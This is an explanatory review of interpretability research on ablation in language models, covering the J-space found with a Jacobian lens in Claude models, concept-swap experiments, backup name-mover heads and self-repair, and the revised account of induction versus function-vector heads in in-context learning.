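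Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without the J-space, the model can still classify, compare and extract, but can no longer form an abstract description of its context and generate new content from it. The TriviaQA result fits this account less well than the others. Anthropic's summary of the research lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, yet removing it badly damaged performance on trivia questions. Some of these questions combine several clues, which may explain part of the drop.

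Another difference between MMLU and TriviaQA is that MMLU supplies the possible answers. The five tasks on which performance held up can all be answered with a label or with words from the prompt, while the seven on which it collapsed all require the model to produce its own words. So perhaps the model still works out the answer but can't express it, like a patient with damage to Broca's area who understands a question but can't speak. Sparing the ten most likely next tokens only partly protects the model's ability to express answers, because it can also prepare words that it won't write until later. When it writes a rhyming couplet, for example, the lens shows the rhyme word at the start of the line that will end with it.

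The maths problems are evidence against the explanation that the ablation only stopped the model from expressing answers. The final answer is a number whether or not the model writes out its working, so if that explanation were right, written working shouldn't help much. It did help, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because the model can read its intermediate results from its own text instead of holding them in the J-space.

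The table shows only half of a double dissociation, because it includes no second ablation that damages the five surviving tasks and spares the other seven. Those seven could therefore just be easier to disrupt. To get stronger evidence, the experimenters had to keep the subject matter the same and change only what the model had to do with it.

### Replacing one concept with another

To test what the J-space contributes, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another instead of deleting it. For a source word $s$ and a target word $t$, they put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, calculated how much of each the activation contained, and switched the two amounts:

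$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which recovers the two amounts, and $\sigma$ switches them. The rest of the activation stays the same. Switching "spider" and "ant" this way in the question about legs changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. In 50 two-step questions, the swap changed the top answer to the one that fits the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

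The lens vector for "spider" might have contained some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would have replaced the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping intermediate concepts worked earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as one would expect if the model uses "spider" to work out "8".

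In the next experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then labeled the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when the experimenters had inserted a French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

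All four tasks depend on the language of the passage, so this comparison is much better controlled than the one between MMLU and sonnets. The experimenters made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could have used the unaltered passage to continue in Spanish. But the same passage was available when the model named the wrong language, and there its answer followed the swap. The word "Spanish" was also about equally common in the lens readouts for all four tasks. So seeing a concept in the J-space doesn't show that the model is using it for the task at hand.

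In some tasks, the relevant information doesn't appear in the J-space at all. Gurnee and colleagues had the model continue text with line breaks at a regular width. It broke its lines in about the right place, though no numbers appeared in the lens anywhere in the prompt. When they asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the model answered 46. A swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties changed this answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the same swap changed the answer from F to S, but it had no effect on where the model broke its lines. Across eleven passages, the model therefore seems to have tracked line length in some other form and brought the count into the J-space when a question required it.

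These swaps all use lens vectors, so they can't show whether another representation of the same concept would work as well. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations over many prompts that imply China in different ways, then subtracted the average across all the concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, which held 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. They then used each part to swap concepts in 90 two-step questions.

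| What the experimenters swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part only | 61% |
| Remainder only | 28% |
| Remainder only, with the concept's J-space contents held fixed | 6% |

The smaller part had more than twice the effect of the larger one. The last row shows that much of the remainder's effect also passes through the J-space. When only the remainder is swapped, later layers can still write the new concept into the J-space, and holding the J-space contents at their normal values blocks this route. The 6% that is left may come from another route, or from related lens vectors that the experimenters didn't hold fixed.

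This is the best evidence that unspoken reasoning uses the J-space in particular, rather than any available representation of the concept. But even swapping the J-space part failed on 39% of trials. In a separate set of swaps, failures mostly occurred when the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens.

**Naming and avoiding.** Another experiment distinguishes the J-space's role in producing output from its other uses. A sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one, and removed the lens vector for the implied concept. When they removed it in the late layers (75 to 92), the model became less likely to say "France" in both cases, so the late J-space seems to help produce the output. When they removed it in the early part of the J-space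 (layers 38 to 54), the model could still name France, but it failed to avoid France about five times as often. Removing another concept from the same category, with a perturbation of equal size, had a much smaller effect. The lens vector for "France" in those earlier layers can therefore matter even when the model's task is to name a different country.

### Effects on reports of experience

Gurnee and colleagues also asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness. Sonnet 4.5 ordinarily answers in the language of thoughts and feelings. When they removed the ten strongest lens vectors from layers 38 to 54, it still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in a detached, mechanical style. The same happened in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, two larger Claude models.

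The experimenters used stricter controls than removing random directions. They disturbed the activations by the same amount, at the same layers and positions, but along directions from other sources. The style barely changed, which is good evidence that the effect comes from the J-space and not from the size of the disturbance.

The result provides little evidence about whether Claude has experiences, because the ablation had the same effect when the model described other people. When asked to imagine someone opening a letter after years of silence, the ablated model wrote something closer to a log of events. Unlike the larger models, Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its style changed, so fluency may not separate cleanly from other abilities in every model.

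### What the lens misses

The lens has one vector per token, and many concepts don't have a single-token name. "Photosynthesis" appears in it only as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried swapping the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven", but this didn't change a model's answer about the composer's nationality as intended. When they built vectors for the full names with a different method, the swap changed the answer from Russian to German. So the model also reasons with representations outside the J-space as the lens defines it, and a task it can still do after the ablation may depend on some of them.

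In one set of trials, the experimenters swapped countries, months, animals or number words in simple prompts such as "the capital of France is". The answer changed as expected in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it in a form that doesn't match the lens vectors.

In at least one calculation, part of the work seems to happen outside the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 through the intermediate results 21 and 42, and both numbers appear in the lens. Swapping 42 for 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, which suggests that the model completes the first addition without the J-space. Removing the J-space can therefore break a chain of reasoning even if some of the steps happen outside it.

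The split between the J-space and the remainder isn't unique, because there are more lens vectors than dimensions and different sets of them can fit the same activation about equally well. The fitting procedure picks vectors one at a time, and sometimes it picks a related word before settling on the right one a few layers later. Another procedure might change the figures of 61% and 28%, though the gap between them is wide.

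The lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, but Gurnee and colleagues also don't know whether these layers lack such content or hold it in a form that the lens can't read. The lens relates each layer to the final one by a single average, which may be a poor approximation across so many layers. They have some evidence, obtained without the lens, that layer 38 is a real boundary. When they fed the model a blend of two country names, the early layers represented the blend in proportion, but from about layer 38 the activations settled sharply on one country or the other.

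Nobody can yet predict which tasks need the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no criterion for doing so. They describe the tasks that survive its removal as automatic, and they suggest that independence from the J-space could define automatic processing in a language model. Under that definition, automatic tasks survive the ablation by construction. The claim that they survive would be more informative if researchers could first classify new tasks as automatic or not, and then predict the results.

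### Replications

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the research at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he accepts the paper's key claims, including that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives access to it. He and his collaborators replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another developer, so these findings are unlikely to be specific to Claude. Nanda expects the lens to be useful but limited in practice, for instance for generating hypotheses when an audit finds strange behaviour.

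*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt to replicate the results on a much older and smaller model. This doesn't necessarily count against the results for Claude and Qwen, because Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and say they don't know whether smaller ones have a J-space that works the same way, or any at all. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced that the lens was available for twelve open models on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the insides of language models, so other researchers can now look for a J-space themselves.

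## Why can a capability survive the removal of a mechanism that produces it?

A capability can survive an ablation because another part of the model produces the same answer. The ablation effect is then small or zero, even if the removed part produced the answer in the intact model. A small effect is therefore poor evidence that a part is unimportant.

### Two parts that are each enough

Suppose that parts A and B of a model can each answer a set of questions without the other. The model scores 90 if at least one of them works and 10, the score for guessing, if neither does. This arrangement is an OR gate. In an AND gate, the model needs both parts to score 90.

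| Parts removed | Score in the OR gate | Score in the AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| A | 90 | 10 |
| B | 90 | 10 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |

In the OR gate, removing either part alone costs nothing, but removing both costs 80 points. An experimenter who removed parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters. In the AND gate, removing either part costs 80 points, so the two effects add up to 160, twice the loss from removing both. The interaction between A and B measures this mismatch:

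$$\text{interaction} = \text{effect}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{effect}(A) - \text{effect}(B)$$

It is +80 in the OR gate, −80 in the AND gate, and zero if the two parts contribute independently.

Shapley values, which Fakhar and Hilgetag used on their Space Invaders network, avoid the misleading zeros. In the OR gate, A adds 80 points if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 40, as is B's. But the values in the AND gate are also 40 each, because A adds nothing if it joins first and 80 if it joins second. A Shapley value can therefore show that a part contributes, but not whether it has a substitute. To learn that, the experimenter has to compare the effect of removing each part alone with the effect of removing both.

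With three interchangeable parts, even the pairs show nothing. The score falls only when the experimenter removes all three.

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it, the break didn't depend on either stone alone. David Hume wrote in 1748 that a cause is something without which the effect would never have existed, and David Lewis formalized this idea in 1973. On the simple version of this theory, neither stone broke the window, because it would have broken without that stone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers assume this theory whenever they ablate one component and look for a change, and so systematically miss causes that have a duplicate. Lewis later accepted that an effect can have a cause it doesn't depend on in this way.

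A backup is a slightly different case, which philosophers call preemption. Here the second person throws her stone only if the first person misses. The first person's stone breaks the window, so the second person never throws. Removing the second person changes nothing, and that result is accurate because she did nothing on this occasion. Removing the first person gives a misleading result, because the second person then breaks the window and the first person's throw seems to have made no contribution.

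Mueller also discusses an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, removing a component can change what a backup does, and the answer can then depend on the backup, yet the answer stays the same. An experimenter who records only the answer will miss the change in the backup.

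It can help to measure effects on a feature that comes before the answer. Other researchers had traced how Pythia 70M, a very small language model, continues numbered lists. They had kept only features that affected the output, so their circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but nothing that fed into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature and found a chain leading to it, from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

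### The backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Researchers first noticed this problem in a language model while tracing the circuit for the Mary-and-John task. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified 26 of them that do most of the work. In outline, these heads carry out three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared in the sentence.
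2. Others use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three heads called name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

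"Interpretability in the Wild" found the name movers by changing each attention head's output only along its direct path to the final scores. It also checked that these heads copy names in general. If a name mover attended only to a given name, that name would be among the five tokens it promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Most types of head in the circuit had several copies, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They simultaneously replaced the output of each of the three known name movers with its mean, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search in the damaged model, they found other heads now writing the correct name, and they labeled the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names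 about equally, and two had favoured "John", the wrong answer.

The capability survived the removal of all three known name movers, so something else had to be supplying the name. Wang and colleagues therefore knew that their account was incomplete and where to look for the missing part.

The backups also persuaded them that a circuit needs a stricter test than faithfulness, which asks only how well the circuit performs by itself. In the OR gate, a circuit that contained only A would be perfectly faithful and still leave out B. In GPT-2 Small, a smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. They removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compared the average logit differences, $F$:

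$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If $C$ contains only A, and $K$ is also A, then removing $K$ leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still has B, and the resulting gap is evidence that $C$ is incomplete. A complete circuit would show a small gap for every possible $K$. The number of possible sets doubles with each head in the circuit, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced small gaps. But when they built up $K$ one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap, they found sets with a gap as large as 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The circuit was therefore incomplete even though it included the backups.

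### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it learns not to rely too heavily on any of them. *The Hydra Effect*, a paper from Google DeepMind, reports similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only explanation.

They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated its layers one at a time. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score drops when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the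 direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also break whatever depends on the layer.

Ablating an attention layer sometimes caused a later attention layer to compensate by contributing more to the answer. The late MLP blocks, which tend to lower the score of the top answer in the intact model, also lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted the answer was gone. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The relationship between a layer's direct effect and the compensation for it was closest at layer 23 of 32, with 92% of the variance explained, and almost all of the compensation there came from the MLP blocks.

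A toy model in the paper shows why an experimenter who sees only the answer can't tell these changes apart. Let $u$ be the input, $x = u$ the output of an early part, and $y = x + f$ the final output, where $f$ is a later part's contribution. If the later part always cancels the early one, $f = -x$ and $y$ is always 0. If it acts as a backup, $f$ is 0 when $x$ is intact and $u$ when $x$ is set to 0, so $y$ is always $u$. Setting $x$ to 0 doesn't change $y$ in either case.

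These experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text of the kind the models had seen in training. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{change in the correct token's score} - \text{change in the head's direct effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3.

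Self-repair was substantial on average for many heads in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the model did better with the head removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all self-repair, and they described two that explain part of it.

**Rescaling.** Before the model converts the residual stream into token scores, LayerNorm divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains has a larger effect on the scores. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the smaller divisor raises the remaining score by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output changed. In many layers,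 rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as rough. A capability may therefore survive an ablation partly because of rescaling, which has nothing to do with the task.

Removing a mechanism can also reduce the opposition to it. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a score and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting $0.7x$. Together they add $0.3x$. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts that amount, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda traced this effect in MLP blocks to a few neurons at a time, and found that these neurons vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that did most to offset the head's removal on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

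Rushing and Nanda also suggest a more speculative reason why models contain backups. Each layer may refine a running estimate instead of passing its work along a fixed chain. On this view, an early layer writes into the stream that a name is needed. The first head able to supply one does so, and also writes that the name has been supplied. If the experimenter removes that head, the stream still indicates that a name is needed, and a later head can supply it. As evidence, the backup name movers move names in some ordinary text, and they begin to do so on the Mary-and-John task if they receive the version of the stream that the name movers normally read. But self-repair doesn't seem to occur for induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, so the account probably doesn't apply to every kind of head.

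Imperfect self-repair is less of a problem for tracing circuits than perfect self-repair would be. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so these tend to stand out even if self-repair hides most of their effect. Components of moderate importance are easier to misjudge.

### Do other parts switch on, or were they active all along?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that seem to compensate for an ablation respond to the removed signal all the time, and that the ablation only reveals this. They therefore reject the picture suggested by the word "backup", of a part that waits until something fails.

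To tell whether a part switches on suddenly or responds in proportion to the loss, they needed to weaken a signal gradually, because deleting a component gives only one result, which fits both possibilities. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked which were true. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

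Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner statement. Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \quad \text{where } m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2} \text{ and } \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron's value. At +1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it has a neutral value halfway between its values for the two statements, and at −1 it has its value for the opposite statement.

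Any replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so $m$ is 4 and $\Delta$ is −4. Zero ablation then has a dose of −2, which means it inserts a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement would produce, rather than just removing the signal for "true". If the average over the reference set is 4.4, mean ablation has a dose of 0.2, which is close to neutral. But if another pair has activations of 4.1 and 3.9, replacing them with the same mean gives a dose of 4, far above the normal value. The same ablation method therefore applies different doses to different pairs, even though the experimenter didn't choose to vary the dose.

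Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later part $r$ contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. (The parts were neurons or other directions fixed by the model's weights.) Between −1 and +1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the part contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the part responds to the core. A counterweight is a part with a negative slope, which works against the core's signal, and a relay is a part with a positive slope, which passes the signal on.

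One neuron in Gemma-2-9B shows how a counterweight can look like a repair. For true statements, its fitted values are −0.33 for $\text{own}_r$ and −0.73 for $\gamma_r$. At a dose of +1, it therefore pushes against the correct verdict by 1.06 in the intact model, but by only 0.33 with the core at neutral. This change reduces the verdict's loss by 0.73, even though the neuron still pushes against the correct verdict.

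Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 also predicted the results at −½ and +½, typically to within 9% of a direction's range. The size of a direction's slope correlated with how closely its input weights lined up with what the core writes, so researchers may be able to identify likely compensators before ablating anything.

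Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Mary-and-John task, using two name movers as the core. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that the intervention could reach, seven followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five were backup name movers. The steepest slope was −0.89, for a head that Wang and colleagues had already found to lower the score of the correct name. The next steepest was −0.13.

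If the argument is right, the method caused some of the noise in earlier studies, because even a part with a fixed slope will seem to repair different amounts when the dose varies between prompts. For example, mean ablation of the two name movers was neutral on average, but for one of them it fell outside the range from −1 to +1 in 40% of pairs.

The straight line is good evidence against a part that does nothing until the core fails and then switches on, but it is compatible with a part that behaves much like a backup. If $\text{own}_r$ were +0.7 and $\gamma_r$ were −0.7, the part would contribute nothing in the intact model and 0.7 once the core was neutral. A single deletion would make it look like a dormant backup, though it would still be a counterweight by the definition above. Ahmad and colleagues report that some of the later directions were inert in the intact model, while others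 opposed the verdict. So their law describes how these parts respond to the loss of the core, but a negative slope alone doesn't show that a part opposed the verdict in the intact model.

They also state several limits:

- The main experiments cover one task, and they measure only a single word of the model's answer.
- The doses of −½ and +½ lie between doses used in the fit, so they show that the response is smooth, not that it is exactly straight. A slightly curved line predicted them better.
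- Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds.
- In GPT-2 Small, the results depend heavily on the measurement at +1. Without it, two of the heads that the core can reach no longer pass the test, and one that it can't reach does.

Rescaling by LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than the roughly 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. The studies used different tasks and measured compensation differently, so the two figures don't directly conflict. But they do suggest that the causes of self-repair vary between settings, which makes a single law for all self-repair harder to accept.

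### Searching for what an ablation misses

Removing parts in combination can reveal redundancy, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. If testing each set took one second, testing every triple would take less than six days. But the three name movers and their eight backups make a set of eleven, and testing all of the roughly nine quadrillion sets of that size would take about 300 million years. A model as large as GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads, has over 42 million pairs of heads. These figures count only whole heads, but the redundant parts might be neurons or directions.

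A known mechanism makes the search much cheaper. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues remove a known set of components $S$, then measure how much more each other component matters than it did before:

$$\text{score of } u = \text{size of } u\text{'s effect with } S \text{ removed} - \text{size of } u\text{'s effect with } S \text{ intact}$$

In the OR gate, let $S$ be part A. Removing B has no effect on performance while A is present but lowers it by 80 points once A is gone, so B's score is 80. An irrelevant part scores 0 because removing it has no effect in either condition. A part that matters equally in both conditions also scores 0, so the score distinguishes backups from parts that are merely important.

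Gong and colleagues prove that a comparison of this kind is necessary. They construct a model in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activations and the same effect on the output when either is changed slightly or removed alone. The two differ only after the primary component is removed, so no score based on those measurements in the intact model can tell them apart.

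For GPT-2 Small, the method tests 141 candidate heads with and without the three name movers, which takes 284 evaluations including two reference runs. Gong and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had found. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance. The method scored 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

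To test whether any similarly heavy damage would make the same heads more important, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall disturbance to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an AUC of about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

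The experiments also confirm that these heads preserve the capability. Removing the name movers lowered the gap between the two names' scores by only 0.28, from 2.57. The gap shrank sharply when Gong and colleagues also held the heads they had found at their normal outputs, which kept those heads from responding to the loss. Removing the name movers and the documented backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, as expected of parts that can replace one another.

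Adding the heads found by the method to a circuit that lacked them roughly halved the circuit's incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24. On eight other models, circuits extended with this method were more complete than circuits extended with the same number of random heads, though these models have no list of known backup heads to check the results against.

The method ranks parts whose effects grow, so it would probably miss a counterweight like the neuron in Gemma, whose influence shrinks when the core is removed. Finding everything that preserves a capability may therefore require both kinds of experiment.

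It also needs a known mechanism to start from. If A and B are both undiscovered, removing either one alone shows nothing, and the experimenter has no reason to choose one of them as $S$. Researchers avoided this problem in GPT-2 Small because Wang and colleagues had looked at what heads write directly to the output, which revealed the name movers even though the model could do without them. Redundant parts in the middle of a computation, which don't write directly to the output, would be harder to find this way.

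### Rebuilding a deleted concept

A model can also recover without a backup component, by repeating the same computation. The clearest example comes from looped transformers, which send the residual stream through the same layers several times. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times for each token it predicts. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues developed to find the J-space, to locate the direction of the concept a question depended on, then removed that direction.

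| Removed from Ouro | Correct answers that survived |
|---|---|
| One concept's direction, in loops 2 to 4 | 71% |
| One concept's direction, in loop 2 only | 42 of 42 |
| Ten directions, in loop 2 only | 6 of 42 |

The middle result doesn't rule out that the model uses the concept in loop 2, because loops 3 and 4 can work it out again from the rest of the text. Removing ten directions took away too much for those loops to rebuild. Removing ten directions for random words left 87–97% of answers correct across the three models in the study, so the number of directions removed doesn't alone explain the effect.

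Wang and Reid observed this recovery in another experiment, in which they replaced a concept in loop 2 instead of deleting it. When the replacement failed to change the final answer, it had usually worked at first. At the end of loop 2, the answer that fits the new concept had a median rank of 7 among all possible next tokens. By the end of loop 4, it had fallen to 44, and the original answer ranked first again. Replacing the concept in loop 2 alone changed 21% of answers, compared with 38% when they repeated the replacement in loops 2 to 4.

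Not all looped models recover this way. Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers, 16 times in these experiments, and receives the encoded input again at every repetition. Removing a single concept direction near the end left 17 of 28 answers correct, as many as removing it in all three places that Wang and Reid tested. No repetitions remained in which the model could rebuild the concept. When they cut off the repeated input halfway through, the answer disappeared from the lens within one repetition, so Huginn seems to maintain a concept by continually recomputing it.

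The two models differ in training as well as design, so we can't tell which difference matters. But the results show that an ablation can fail because it is too narrow or ends too soon. The same applies to conventional transformers, because later layers can write a deleted direction back in. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-space across a range of layers, which gave Claude fewer chances to rebuild what they had deleted.

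### Relearning after further training

All of these recoveries happen while the model's weights stay fixed. A damaged model can also regain a capability through further training, which changes its weights. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) permanently removed, or pruned, neurons associated with particular concepts and then retrained the models. Performance returned quickly. The concepts reappeared partly in neurons that already responded to similar meanings, and more advanced concepts moved to earlier layers.

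Relearning is weaker evidence of a hidden mechanism than survival in a model with fixed weights. If GPT-2 Small still names Mary immediately after losing its name movers, whatever supplies the name must already be in the model. If a model recovers only after more training, it may have kept most of what it needed, or the new data may have taught it the concept again. One way to tell which is to use the same data to train a model that never had the concept, and compare how quickly the two models learn it. Much faster recovery in the pruned model would suggest that pruning left something useful behind.

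## Have later discoveries changed what earlier ablations were taken to show?

In several well-known cases, later researchers confirmed much of an ablation result but changed the conclusion drawn from it. The clearest case is in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. Researchers first attributed this ability to one kind of attention head, and ablations seemed to support that explanation. They later found another kind of head that matters more for learning a task from examples.

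### Induction heads

Suppose a text mentions Marie Curie and later contains the word "Marie" again. The model can predict "Curie" in two steps:

1. A head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it. At "Curie", it records "Marie".
2. At the second "Marie", a head in a later layer looks for a position with that record, finds "Curie" and raises its score.

The head in the second step is an induction head. Elhage and colleagues described such heads in 2021, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that they might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts text once it has read more of it. If $L_t$ is the average loss on the $t$-th token, then

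$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

This difference improved during training when induction heads formed. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads made it worse. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence causal for these small models and only correlational for larger models with MLP blocks.

But "in-context learning" more often means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". That word doesn't appear in the prompt, so a head that only copies can't supply it.

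### Function-vector heads

Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) found that certain heads produce a compact representation of the task, such as "name the capital". Adding this representation, called a function vector, to the model's activations made the model perform the task without any examples. The heads that produce it are called function-vector (FV) heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much the head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. For the FV score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer taught the task. They then set the head's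 output to $\bar{a}$, its average over intact prompts for that task, and measured how far the correct answer recovered:

$$\text{FV score} = p(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled examples, head set to } \bar{a}) - p(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled examples})$$

In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were still related, because in most models the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

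This relationship can mislead an experimenter who removes many heads at once. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so the top 10% by induction score is about 102 heads. Many of the best FV heads would be among them, and the experimenter could mistake damage from losing FV heads for damage from losing induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed the top 1–20% of heads on one score, then repeated the ablation while sparing any head in the top 2% on the other score.

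They used mean ablation, ablated randomly chosen heads as a control, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. To avoid choosing heads on the same tasks they used for testing, they calculated the FV scores on 26 other tasks.

| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top FV heads | About the same as removing random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger effect, in models above 345 million parameters |
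| FV heads, sparing the top induction heads | Large damage, with a wider gap over induction heads in larger models | The smaller effect in those models |

When Yin and Steinhardt didn't spare any heads, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random ones. Earlier researchers had therefore measured a real effect, but much of it probably came from heads with both properties. The results also held under two other forms of ablation, including zero ablation.

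The table resembles a double dissociation, except that it compares two measures that had shared a name instead of two separate tasks. Yin and Steinhardt consider the confusion of these measures the main reason their results disagree with earlier work. Model size also contributed, because the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model. However, the gap in token-loss difference shrank as models grew, so that part of the pattern is weaker in large models.

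Removing induction heads had little effect on few-shot accuracy, and self-repair is unlikely to be the reason. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to a fifth of all heads at once, and Rushing and Nanda had found little sign of self-repair for induction heads. However, the function vector (FV) heads that Yin and Steinhardt left in place might have partly compensated for the loss.

### Later tests of the revised account

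In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations on three models of about 3 billion parameters. One was a conventional transformer, one had started with four layers and grown by duplicating them during training, and one ran a block of layers twice. In all three, removing FV heads damaged few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

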